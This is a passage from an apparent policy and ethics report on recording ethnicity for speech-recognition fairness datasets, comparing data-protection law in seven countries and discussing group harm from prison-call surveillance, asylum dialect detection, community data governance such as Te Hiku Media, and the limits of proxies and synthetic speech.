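The CNIL has even allowed direct questions about ethnic groups. SFdS (2009), the French statistical society's record of a public discussion, describes surveys on female genital cutting and on migration between Africa and Europe. Among citizens of the same country, emigration rates could differ fivefold between ethnic groups, and rates of cutting could range from 0 to 100%. The countries of origin ask about ethnic group in their own censuses, and France's partners in the surveys used the question without hesitation. The CNIL accepted these arguments despite the 2007 decision. A team recording speakers of West African languages could cite the precedent, though it would have to show that ethnic group explains something about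 speech that first language does not.

The fullest recent guidance is the CNIL's *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025), adopted on 10 April. It covers questionnaires that employers send to their staff to measure diversity, though the CNIL notes that parts of it may apply elsewhere after a case-by-case analysis. It sorts sample questions as follows.

| Allowed | Forbidden |
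|---|---|
| Where were you born? (metropolitan France, overseas France, elsewhere in Europe, outside Europe) | Which of these ethnic groups do you belong to? (Asian, Latin American, Arab, Scandinavian and so on) |
| What was your nationality at birth? | What is your racial origin? |
| How do you think others perceive you? (open answer, or a continent or part of France) | Which race do you belong to? |
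| Have you suffered discrimination at work, and was it because of your name, skin colour, accent or another trait? | |

French employers may not ask staff whether they are Asian, but may ask whether others see them as coming from the Asian continent. The CNIL advises using open questions on this subject, so that nobody can mistake the list of answers for an ethno-racial classification, although its own sample lists continents as answers.

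Explicit consent is still necessary in France, where the CNIL classes perceived ethnic origin as sensitive data and regards explicit consent as the only GDPR exception available for these surveys. Except where the law allows it, storing data that reveals a person's ethnic origin without their express consent is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Neither consent nor anonymity makes the forbidden questions lawful. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous questionnaires, but the CNIL still expects such questionnaires to comply with the 2007 decision.

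Some other CNIL advice would be awkward for a speech dataset. The CNIL advises employers to give staff nothing in return for taking part, but speech projects often pay speakers, and the recommendation does not specify whether volunteers from outside the organisation may be paid. The CNIL also suggests that six months is long enough to keep the answers. To keep them longer, an employer should have a precise need, tell staff beforehand and add safeguards such as secure storage by an outside body. Researchers who intend to reuse a fairness test set for years would have to meet all these conditions.

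### The dispute over the census

Since 2025 the French census has asked everyone where their parents were born. Previously it collected this only for people still living with their parents, most of them minors. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, approved the question in *Délibération n° 2023-134 du 7 décembre 2023* (2023) because parents' birthplace is objective and Insee did not intend to classify people by ethnic origin. Answering is optional, and Insee limits how much detail it publishes. Insee had tested the questionnaire on about 1,200 people, and only 4 to 5% found the new questions too personal, mostly because they did not know where one of their parents was born.

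About 80% of respondents answered the census question on parents' birthplace in its first year, according to The Connexion's *French census criticised for question on parental birthplace* (2026). In January 2026 several unions and anti-racist groups again urged people to leave it blank. They fear it could serve "national preference", the far right's policy of giving French citizens priority for jobs and public aid. LDH's *Recensement de la population* (2026), a leaflet by the French League of Human Rights, adds that completed forms pass through town halls on their way to Insee, so somebody might look at them.

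France's rights ombudsman had requested the question, and researchers supported it. In *Recensement 2025* (2025), a debate in the League's magazine *Droits & Libertés*, the researcher Roxane Silberman makes the case for it. She argues that surveys are too small to examine segregation by neighbourhood or to separate countries of origin, so analysts lump together places that have little in common. The Sonos dataset's Asian group has the same weakness. Silberman also observes that the pay gap between men and women slowly narrowed as people kept measuring it.

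Her opponent, the statistician Stéphane Jugnot, replies that the census form is too short to detect discrimination, because showing that employers treat two groups differently requires comparing people who are alike in education, age and other respects. He considers large surveys and experiments with matched job applications more suitable. He expects the census to help employers compare their workforce with the local population, as employers in Canada have done since a 1986 law, and he thinks parliament should have debated that policy first. He also says psychologists have found that naming and discussing groups strengthens stereotypes, so the figures could increase the prejudice that causes discrimination.

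Jugnot's statistical objection barely applies to speech research. Researchers can measure word error rates directly from recordings and match speakers by age, gender and script before comparing them. His worry about stereotypes is more relevant, because a published finding that software works poorly on "Arab" voices also implies that there is such a thing as an Arab voice.

### Why a record of origin can be dangerous

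During the Second World War the Vichy government, which collaborated with Nazi Germany, recorded which French citizens were Jewish, which made it easier to deport them. In 1941 its national statistics service devised a thirteen-digit number for each person. The first digit encoded sex and legal status, and for people in the colonies it separated Jews from non-Jews. The service also helped the interior ministry issue identity cards and kept track of changes of address, although some of its managers secretly used the same files to prepare a resistance army. Because of this history, French opponents of collecting ethnic data object even when they trust the current statisticians, since others could later use the files for a different purpose.

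The Netherlands had better records before the war, including a population register that followed each person from birth to death. During the occupation, officials adapted it to register Jews and Roma separately. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* reports that 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The register helped the occupiers find people, but these figures cannot show how much it contributed to the deaths, because the countries also differed in how the Germans governed them and how easily people could hide or escape.

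In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly because it had kept records of people's dual nationality that it no longer needed and had used nationality to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. The administration did not need data on ethnicity to do this, because it could use nationality, a supposedly neutral fact of the kind that the French rules call objective.

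Critics of the French rule answer that discrimination continues whether or not anyone counts it. According to Möschel, they argue that social scientists cannot study discrimination properly or propose remedies without ethnic statistics, and that recognition in official statistics would show minorities that public institutions acknowledge what they face. He concludes that the 2007 decision made it much harder to assess how far France's visible minorities suffer discrimination. French anti-discrimination groups were divided. Some of the best known, including SOS Racisme, opposed ethnic statistics, and the official equality body HALDE accepted the 2007 amendment only if it contained enough safeguards.

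In 2009 a government committee, COMEDD, led by the demographer François Héran, reopened the question of ethnic statistics. Opponents mobilised as soon as the committee was created, and some set up a rival group (Sabbagh, 2009). According to COMEDD's report, the committee's proposals had to stay within the existing constitutional framework, which left little room for a new classification.

French policy has often targeted places instead of ethnic groups. Since the early 1980s, France has given extra support to schools in "priority education zones", and the elite college Sciences Po admits some pupils from those schools without its standard examination. The number admitted this way rose from 15 in 2001 to 37 in 2003. Möschel remarks that these zones have a particularly high share of people with an immigrant background, and that the zones are meant to help them. A fairness dataset could similarly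 label speakers by neighbourhood, but it would then measure differences between neighbourhoods rather than between ethnic groups.

### When a country decides that consent is not enough

The GDPR lets the EU or a member state pass a law under which even explicit consent cannot lift the ban on processing special category data. Such a law protects people who are hardly free to refuse, like the mortgage applicant in van Bekkum's example.

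Under Article 9 of Spain's 2018 data protection law, a person's consent alone does not lift the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data if the main purpose is to identify their racial or ethnic origin, religion, ideology, sexual orientation or trade union membership. The GDPR allows countries to limit consent in this way, and its other exceptions to the ban still apply in Spain.

Whether the Spanish rule covers a speech dataset depends on the dataset's main purpose. The researchers want to measure how often software makes mistakes, not to learn that a given speaker is Roma. But an ethnicity label serves only to identify the speaker's ethnicity. A cautious team would look for a legal ground besides consent, such as a law permitting research in the public interest, and treat the consent form as an extra safeguard.

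France's restrictions have a similar effect to Spain's, but they come from the constitution, so they apply even where the GDPR does not, as with anonymous questionnaires. They also depend on how a question is worded, whereas the Spanish law depends on why the researchers are asking.

### Five other countries

Most of the countries below let a volunteer state an ethnicity. They differ more in what the government itself records.

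| Country | What official statistics record | Who may ask about ethnicity | Does consent suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Country of birth of the person and the parents, taken from registers | Anyone with explicit consent; researchers without it in narrow cases | Yes |
| Germany | Citizenship and immigration, of the person and the parents | Anyone with explicit consent; researchers without it if their interest clearly outweighs the person's | Yes |
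| United Kingdom | Self-described ethnic group, with 19 options in the 2021 census of England and Wales | Most organisations, for equality monitoring | Yes, and often it is not required |
| United States | Self-described race and ethnicity, with seven minimum categories | Almost anyone, within state privacy laws | Usually |
| Rwanda | Nothing on ethnicity | In practice, almost nobody | No |

The Netherlands abandoned its traditional census after protests over privacy and now compiles one from registers. Dutch law permits the use of ethnicity data without consent for positive action in favour of a minority, but only if the data concern the country of birth of the person, their parents or their grandparents, or another objective criterion set by law, and the person has not objected in writing. Researchers can also use ethnicity data without consent if the study serves the public interest, asking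 everyone would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and safeguards protect the people concerned. A project that records speakers would struggle to show that asking is impossible, because it is already in contact with each of them.

Germany's official surveys avoid asking about ethnicity as much as France's do, and for similar historical reasons, but no German court has ruled against asking volunteers. In 2020 the community organisation Each One Teach One and its partners ran the Afrozensus, a survey of people of African descent living in Germany. About 6,000 people described their own identities and experiences of racism. A French team could ask most of the same questions about racism, but could not use a fixed list of ethnic groups.

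The British system is the most permissive in Europe. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use ethnicity data without consent to check whether they treat groups equally, as long as they don't use it to make decisions about individuals and stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing. A company could plausibly rely on this provision to test its own speech recognition. English schools collect each pupil's ethnicity and first language from parents, who may decline to answer. Controversy arose in 2016, when the government told schools to ask for pupils' nationality and country of birth as well. Campaigners warned that immigration officials might use the answers, and many parents refused to give them. The government dropped the questions in 2018.

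American officials have recorded race in every census since 1790, at first to count enslaved people separately. The 2024 federal standard combines race and Hispanic origin in one question and adds a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. The Fair-Speech dataset uses seven similar groups. *Measuring diversity at work*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, contrasts the diversity questionnaires that are routine in American companies with the French ban on ethno-racial data. Several American states, however, treat ethnicity as sensitive data and require companies to obtain consent. Since October 2025, companies in Maryland may collect such data only if it is strictly necessary to provide what a consumer has requested, though the law exempts regulated research on human subjects.

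Outside Europe, Rwanda has strict limits on data about ethnicity. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration began issuing identity cards that marked each person as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. During the 1994 genocide, militias at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi and kill them. The government that took power afterwards removed ethnicity from the cards, and the census does not ask about it. Rwanda also has criminal laws against "divisionism" and genocide ideology. These are worded so broadly that few researchers would risk asking volunteers which group they belong to, and a signed consent form would be no defence to a charge.

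Rwanda still runs support programmes for genocide survivors, based on a person's history in 1994, and it refers to the Twa in official documents as a "historically marginalised" population. As in France, the state records circumstances that overlap with ethnicity but avoids the ethnic label.

### One questionnaire in seven countries

Suppose a team records adults and ten-year-olds reading voice commands and wants to share the audio with approved researchers. A form asks participants which ethnic group on a list they belong to, where their parents were born, and what their first language was. Parents answer for their children. The table assumes explicit consent to all three questions.

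| Country | Ethnic group, from a list | Parents' birthplace | First language |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes | Probably |
| Spain | Doubtful with consent alone | Probably | Probably |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | No, in practice | Legally possible, but it can hint at the group | Yes, though it does not separate the groups |

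In France, researchers could replace a list of ethnic categories with an open question about belonging, or ask how speakers think others perceive them. Both questions suit children poorly. A father answering the second for his ten-year-old son would have to guess what the boy believes other people think. Open answers would also give researchers hundreds of different descriptions, and sorting these into "Black", "Arab" and "White" would recreate the list they could not use. Grouping the answers afterwards may be lawful, because the official commentary condemns classifications defined in advance, but it is risky because the CNIL warns against anything resembling an ethno-racial classification.

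One of the CNIL's sample questions, which asks whether people have ever treated the speaker unfairly because of an accent, suits speech research well. Accent affects speech recognition more directly than skin colour or ancestry does, but the question measures how listeners behave and would miss a speaker whose accent causes errors only in software.

In Rwanda, language can't serve as a proxy for ethnicity because Hutu, Tutsi and Twa share Kinyarwanda. Parents' birthplace sometimes can. Many Tutsi families fled to Uganda, Burundi or Congo from 1959 onwards and returned after 1994, so a parent's birth in Uganda may reveal the speaker's ethnicity to anyone who knows this history. A team that follows the spirit of the rule would record only region and age.

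Moving the project's servers abroad would not necessarily avoid the strictest rules. Under France's data protection law, the country's own additions to the GDPR cover anyone who lives in France, wherever the organisation is based. The 2007 decision is a constitutional ruling rather than one of those additions, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a British website that shows French volunteers a list of ethnic groups. The website would still need their explicit consent under the GDPR.

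A team working in all seven countries therefore cannot use a single ethnicity label. It could ask about parents' birthplace and first language in six of them, and add self-described ethnicity in the four that clearly allow it. The French data would then list a Black child whose parents were both born in Lyon as having no foreign parentage, while the British data would list a similar child in Leeds as Black.

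## What do minority communities risk that individual consent does not cover?

A consent form covers only the person who signs it, but speech software learns patterns that a speaker shares with other people. Her recording can help someone build a tool that works on everyone who talks like her, including people who refused to take part. Research ethicists use the term "group harm" for damage that people suffer because they belong to a group, whether or not they gave any data.

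Suppose 200 speakers of a minority dialect let a university publish their recordings, and a police force uses the recordings to train software that detects the dialect in phone calls. The police can then search for calls by any of the dialect's 300,000 speakers. The 200 accepted a risk to themselves, which their consent forms may have described fully. Nobody asked the other 299,800, and their objections would not have stopped the police, because the software needs recordings from only a sample of speakers.

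Neither research ethics nor data protection law deals well with risks to a community as a whole. Under US research rules, ethics boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. The GDPR protects identifiable people, but a statistical model of how a dialect sounds usually doesn't identify anyone.

In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, gave blood samples to Arizona State University for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and some of the results contradicted the tribe's account of its own origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the samples. Better consent forms would have protected the donors, but a published claim about inbreeding affects every member of the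 tribe, including those who gave no blood.

### Searching prison phone calls

American prisons and jails record prisoners' calls, and companies sell software to search them. Verus, from LEO Technologies, transcribes calls with Amazon's speech recognition and flags those that contain chosen keywords. *Listening Beyond the Bars* (Cahn, 2020) reports that New York's state prisons signed a five-year contract in 2017 with Securus, a prison phone company, that included automated analysis of calls. Many of the large prison phone companies have since made AI monitoring a default part of their service, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

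According to Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski's *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*, Suffolk County, New York, ran more than 2.5 million jail calls through the surveillance system Verus between April 2019 and May 2020 and got 96 "actionable intelligence reports", about one for every 26,000 calls. A county official credited the system with preventing suicides and uncovering human trafficking. But staff also searched for *mara*, a Spanish word that can mean a gang or just a group of friends, and Verus flagged a call in which a prisoner told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID outbreak.

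LEO Technologies has defended Verus as "non-biased" because it analyses only words and cannot search by protected characteristics such as race. That defence is weak, since a search for a Spanish word will mostly find people who speak Spanish. It is also out of date, because in July 2026 the company launched Verus Voice AI, which identifies callers by their voices. The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* quotes a product page that invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search for matches in all their recorded conversations.

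Little is known about how accurate these systems are on minority speech. Koenecke and colleagues tested five services, including Amazon's, and The Next Web's *Using AI to analyze prison phone calls could amplify racial biases* cites their results as a reason for alarm, adding that Black men are six times as likely as white men to be in prison. But those tests used interviews and software from before 2020, so the racial gap in accuracy could be wider or narrower on today's prison calls. There is even less evidence on voice matching. Reporters watched a sergeant in Fort Bend County, Texas, review matches that an older Securus product had scored at 83, 79, 55 and 45%. Nobody had checked those scores for accuracy, but the sergeant sent the recordings to prosecutors anyway.

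More accurate software would cause less harm through false alarms but more through correct detections. Suppose a jail scans 100,000 calls and a keyword occurs in 100 of them. A poor system detects it in 60 of the 100 and falsely flags 0.5% of the other calls, about 500. A better one detects it in 90 and falsely flags 0.1%, about 100. The better system raises 400 fewer false alarms but flags 30 more calls in which somebody did say *mara*, perhaps about friends.

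The people detainees talk to by phone are exposed too. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, is looking for a system that would identify both groups by voice. The agency wants to build the voice profiles from millions of archived calls and had set no limit on how long it would keep them, according to *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026). ICE was still collecting information from vendors in late October and had not bought anything.

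### Judging where asylum seekers come from

Since 2017 Germany's asylum office has used software called DIAS to guess an applicant's origin from her dialect. It does this when an applicant over 14 has no valid identity papers or the office doubts them, so the software also judges teenagers. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. An official dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in her mother tongue for two or three minutes.
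2. DIAS compares the recording with statistical models of five Arabic dialects, Dari and Farsi.
3. It produces a report such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.
4. The official uses the report to prepare questions for the asylum interview.

The usable speech may be much shorter than the call. Sounding Out!, a blog on the study of sound, gives an average recording length of 25.7 seconds.

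Germany's migration office, the BAMF, bought most of its outside training data from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which supplies speech collections to researchers. People who once recorded their Arabic for such a collection may therefore have helped set the standard by which Germany now judges refugees. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, the consortium's director, Mark Liberman, said that drawing sharp lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stressed that he was no expert on those languages. The office added Pashto in 2022 and dropped it in April 2023. It still separates Dari from Farsi, which are varieties of one language.

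According to Manzotti's *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers' country of origin*, the government reported that DIAS correctly recognised 80% of Arabic samples in 2017 and 87% in 2023, and 75% of samples in other languages in 2022. More recently the office has put the rate at "up to 85%". A university of applied sciences in Nuremberg evaluated the software in 2024, but the results were still unpublished in June 2026.

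Even 85% accuracy is poor for catching false claims. Suppose 100 of every 2,000 applicants lie about their origin. DIAS will contradict at least 85 of them, but it will also misclassify 15% of the 1,900 who tell the truth, or 285 people. If every wrong result conflicts with the applicant's account, about three-quarters of the contradictions will concern people who told the truth. The office had used the software nearly 10,000 times by April 2018, according to a Bundestag document.

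Officials reply that DIAS only gives a hint. The asylum office, BAMF, instructs its staff to raise contradictions with the applicant at the interview and let her explain them. But she may have no other evidence of where she grew up, and Manzotti doubts that an interviewer can read the report beforehand without becoming prejudiced. People from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and those who have lived in several countries are the hardest to classify, and officials are also most likely to be unsure about them.

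The software has had little success at what it was meant to do. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, concludes that the office's digital tools cost a lot and achieve little. Even so, the EU's asylum agency has announced a ten-year project that includes a shared tool for detecting applicants' languages.

### When is it right not to build a dataset?

These uses give fairness researchers a reason to hesitate before collecting more minority speech. Markl (2022), in *Mind the data gap(s)*, argues that a speech system that makes equally few errors for every group can still harm a marginalised group, because the harm may come from what the owner does with it. Markl's example is prison calls, where better recognition of minority speech may make it easier for the authorities to harm prisoners and their families. Speakers may also lose access to their recordings once a company or public body owns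 them. The most effective course is therefore sometimes to refuse to compile, share or reuse a dataset.

The history of speech collections supports the worry that their purposes change. Markl examines Switchboard-2, a set of American phone conversations that the Linguistic Data Consortium recorded in the late 1990s, with money from the US Department of Defense, to develop software that recognises speakers. Researchers now test ordinary speech recognition on parts of it. Unless the owner forbids it, a collection recorded for speech recognition can also be used to develop software that recognises speakers.

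Refusing to contribute recordings also has drawbacks for minority communities. *Considerations for Ethical Speech Recognition Datasets* (Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2023) points out that models trained on unrepresentative speech discriminate against people with other dialects, accents and ways of speaking. It calls for targeted collection from the people who will use a system, and legal protection for those who supply the data. Without a labelled dataset, a Black patient whose doctor's dictation software garbles her words cannot show that the software does this to Black patients in general. Markl accepts much of this, and writes that both exclusion and inclusion can harm a community, depending on the context.

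Whether withholding recordings protects a community depends largely on whether the harmful user needs the researcher's data. Securus does not need it, because it has its own recordings. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* reports that the company trained a model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, and that prisoners probably did not know their calls would be used this way. If every university stopped recording African American English tomorrow, Securus would still have those calls, and the public would lose the evidence of how often such systems mistranscribe its speakers. Germany's asylum office, by contrast, had to buy recordings, so a supplier that refused to sell would have made DIAS harder to build.

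The risk also depends on the dataset's size and labelling. About 35 speakers per group are enough to reveal a ten-point gap in word error rate, and a few hours of their speech would add little to a company's training data. Thousands of hours labelled by dialect are much more useful for building a dialect detector. The case for refusal is therefore strong for a large labelled collection of speech from people whom a state is trying to identify, but weak for the small test sets that fairness research usually needs, provided their owners keep them under control.

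### Principles for community control

Besides publishing or refusing to publish, researchers can let the community decide. Indigenous peoples have developed this approach furthest, after a long history of outsiders collecting and keeping their knowledge. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles in 2019. First Nations in Canada, the Indigenous peoples there other than the Inuit and Métis, have used the OCAP principles since 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre now holds the trademark.

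| Set | Principle | What it asks of a speech researcher |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | Collective benefit | Agree in advance what the community will gain, such as software that works for its speakers |
| CARE | Authority to control | Let the community's own institutions decide who uses the recordings and for what |
| CARE | Responsibility | Report back, and train community members to run the work themselves |
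| CARE | Ethics | Judge harms from the community's point of view, including harms from later uses |
| OCAP | Ownership | Treat the recordings as the community's collective property |
| OCAP | Control | Get its approval at every stage, from the choice of labels to publication |
| OCAP | Access | Make sure the community can obtain data about itself, wherever they are |
| OCAP | Possession | Keep the files where the community physically controls them |

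Possession is the most demanding requirement. A university can sign an agreement that the recordings belong to a First Nation and still keep them on its own server, where a court could order their release or a new owner of the project could gain access to them. If the First Nation holds the files, nobody else can release them.

A team testing speech recognition on First Nations children under OCAP would need the community's agreement as well as each parent's permission and the child's assent. It could run the software on the community's computers and take away only error rates, which it would publish with the community's approval.

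Neither set of principles is law, but Canada's ethics policy for publicly funded research requires researchers to engage with an Indigenous community whose welfare a study is likely to affect. Collective control also creates a risk, since leaders can block studies that would embarrass them or that many members want. To allow for this, the Canadian policy lets researchers examine the conduct of Indigenous governments without going through those leaders as they normally would.

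### Te Hiku Media

The best-known working example in speech technology is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. It is a charity, founded in 1990, that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ (2024), the national public broadcaster. In 2018 it asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and about 2,500 volunteers supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It also had three decades of radio recordings, about 1,000 hours of them digitised.

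*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that Te Hiku used this material to build speech recognition that is 92% accurate on te reo Māori, better than the attempts of large international companies. Accuracy falls to 82% on speech that mixes Māori and English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (Telkom University, 2026). If accuracy means the share of words transcribed correctly, the software gets about one word in twelve wrong in Māori and more than one in six wrong in mixed speech.

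Te Hiku publishes its terms as a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, the licence forbids uses for discrimination or surveillance, and contributors keep ownership of their data. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send audio to its transcription service remain guardians of that audio and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. All of Te Hiku's outside partnerships come under the licence, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. By contrast, anyone may use Mozilla's Common Voice recordings to build a tool for monitoring calls.

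Community control has also led to demands about accuracy. When RNZ offered Te Hiku recordings from its archive in 2024, it ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the two had agreed. It also asked for a review of whether the tools were improving on dialects and on names no longer in use. Such a review is a form of fairness testing, and the people who requested it knew which words the software was likely to miss.

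A licence binds only those who get the data from Te Hiku. The media-monitoring company Isentia launched its own Māori speech recognition in 2023 (Scoop, *Language Accessibility Drives Speech Recognition Innovation From Isentia*), and OpenAI's Whisper can also transcribe Māori. A government that wanted to monitor Māori speakers could therefore do so without Te Hiku's help. The five iwi have still gained a good tool of their own and a say over how others use their archive.

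Te Hiku is now passing on its methods. Its Papa Reo programme, which the New Zealand government funds for seven years, is meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build speech tools without giving up their data, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Others have taken up the idea of guardianship. In May 2026 the researcher Te Taka Keegan was discussing a new synthetic Māori voice with the three iwi of its speaker, Katipa. Keegan wants the iwi, not the university, to be its guardians, and has not released it to the public. Katipa's consent alone would have been enough to publish the voice under ordinary research rules.

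### Who speaks for speakers of African American English?

Te Hiku could ask five iwi because iwi are organisations with members and leaders. Speakers of African American English live all over the United States and have no council to ask. Who belongs is also unclear, since many Black Americans do not use the dialect, or use it only with family.

Some communities have a local body that researchers could ask for permission. Princeville, the North Carolina community in Koenecke and colleagues' study, was founded by people freed from slavery and is now an incorporated town with an elected board. But the board could speak only for Princeville, and a dialect detector trained on the town's residents would also work, to some extent, on callers in Washington or Houston who did not elect the board.

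A university can act as guardian instead. In June 2025 Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, and Google presented about 600 hours of recorded African American English from speakers in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and planned to share them first with other historically Black colleges, while Google may use them to improve its products. This transfers control to Howard, which can refuse a company that wants the recordings for monitoring prison calls. But Howard's authority comes from its history and reputation. The speakers did not choose it and cannot replace it, and a university has its own interests, including good relations with a partner as rich as Google.

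Neither a civil rights organisation nor a single spokesman can represent every view in a community. Markl notes that language communities are not uniform. Some speakers of African American English have relatives in prison who are afraid to talk freely on calls. Others have received threats from prisoners and want the calls monitored, a use that the prison phone company Securus cites in its defence. A researcher who consults only a campaign group or only a sheriff's office will hear just one of these views.

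The researchers could set up a paid panel of speakers from several regions, including people with family in prison and people who rely on speech software at work. The panel would decide which uses the licence forbids and could stop the release of the recordings. It could not claim to represent millions of people, but it would be useful for raising objections the researchers had missed, in time for them to act. To limit the researchers' influence, somebody else should choose the members, for instance by drawing lots among volunteers, and the panel should publish its reasons.

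Where the panel splits, the researchers should hold the recordings back, because they can still release them later but could not recall them.

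## Can proxies, synthetic speech or restricted access replace open recordings?

When a panel or an ethics board withholds recordings from open release, other researchers can test on data with a less sensitive proxy for ethnicity, on synthetic speech, or on the original recordings under restricted access. Only restricted access keeps both the real voices and the real ethnicity labels, so only this option lets researchers measure a gap between Black and white children directly. However, outsiders cannot freely check the result.

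### Region, first language or birthplace instead of ethnicity

A proxy is a recorded attribute that researchers use in place of one they did not record, and it is sometimes the better variable. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, mentions researchers who prefer attributes closer to the root cause of a disparity. Region and first language shape pronunciation directly, so a team testing whether a reading app fails children who speak Turkish at home should record the home language.

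Proxies work badly when the question is about ethnicity itself, because they are only loosely linked to it. Suppose the true word error rate is 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, the averages that Koenecke and colleagues found. A team records only which side of a city each person lives on, and 60% of speakers on the east side are Black, compared with 10% on the west side. If the other speakers are white and each group's error rate is the same on both sides, the team will measure a gap of 0.08 between the two sides, half the true gap of 0.16 between Black and white speakers.

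east: 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.286

west: 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.206

The measured gap is 8 points, although the true gap is 16. In general:

measured gap = (a − b) × true gap

Here a is the share of Black speakers in the group that the proxy treats as Black, and b is their share in the other group. The smaller gap is also harder to detect. With a spread of 0.15 between speakers, the formula from Herron and colleagues gives a sample of about 14 speakers per group for a gap of 16 points and about 55 for a gap of 8.

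Even an accurate proxy can substantially understate the gap between groups when the minority is small. Suppose a proxy correctly classifies 80% of 100 Black speakers and 95% of 900 white speakers. It is right for 93.5% of people, but it marks 80 Black and 45 white speakers as Black. Only 64% of the speakers it marks as Black are Black, compared with about 2% of those it marks as white, so a true gap of 16 points shrinks to about 10. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) prove in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that, in general, each estimate becomes a weighted mixture of the true values for several groups.

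Broad categories lose information too. Lin and colleagues criticise datasets that group Nigerian, Kenyan and Indian English as "Non Native", because software may work well for one and badly for another. Parents' birthplace, the substitute used in France, raises b because it counts Black families who have lived in France for generations as part of the majority.

A team could correct the estimate if it knew a and b. In the city example, dividing 8 points by 0.5 gives the true 16. But to learn a and b, the team has to ask at least some speakers for their ethnicity. Van Bekkum warns against using official postcode statistics instead, which describe the whole population and not the people a system deals with. The correction also assumes that the error rate for Black speakers is the same on the east and west sides, which the team cannot check without ethnicity labels from both.

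### Guessing ethnicity from a name or a voice

American regulators have often estimated race from surnames and addresses. The usual method combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular version of the method estimated it at 24.1.

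The method fails because it gives Black and white voters with the same surname and neighbourhood the same estimate, even though they vote differently. McCartan and colleagues' correction raised the figure to 48.5, but it assumes that surname is unrelated to party among people with the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. A speech project using it would have to keep names and addresses, which designers remove from recordings to protect the speakers.

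Software could guess ethnicity from the voice instead, but the guess is sensitive data, just like the label it replaces. Van Bekkum lists inference from proxies as one way organisations collect such data. Under the European court rulings described earlier, even a wrong guess is probably sensitive data.

The guesses would also make the gap look too large. A classifier that goes by accent would probably miss Black speakers who use few features of African American English, as in Rochester, and speech recognition tends to make fewer errors for them. Xin and colleagues found errors in both directions when they compared estimated with self-reported race in data on car insurance premiums.

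### Training on synthetic children and accents

Developers can use voice cloning to produce extra training data. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) took one clip of about four seconds from each of 80 children and generated 200 sentences in each voice. They further trained a small version of Whisper on this synthetic speech and tested it on real recordings of other children, aged 7 to 12, telling stories from pictures.

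In *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026) generated Indian- and Korean-accented English to fine-tune speech recognition. They adapted a speech generator to one speaker of each accent, using about 36 seconds of audio, and had a language model rewrite the pronunciation of American sentences. *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026) describes synthetic audio for radio speech, for which the team had only 72 minutes of real training data.

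| Real speech in the test | WER with no further training | After synthetic speech only | After real speech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children telling stories (Goodarzi and colleagues) | 19.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Indian-accented English (Halychanskyi and colleagues, mean of three speakers) | 25.6% | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Korean-accented English (Halychanskyi and colleagues, mean of three speakers) | 23.4% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
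| Air traffic control | — | 28.1% | 22.7% |

Synthetic speech brought 60 to 70% of the improvement that real recordings did for accented speech, but only about 30% for children's speech. Adding it to the real children's recordings brought no further improvement (9.2%).

Part of the gain has little to do with the voices. Goodarzi and colleagues got almost the same error rate with voices cloned from five children (17.4%) as from 80 (17.0%). When the storytellers' cloned voices spoke sentences from science lessons instead, the error rate rose to 24.5%, worse than with no extra training. That part of the gain apparently came from the transcripts of children telling stories, which come from real recordings.

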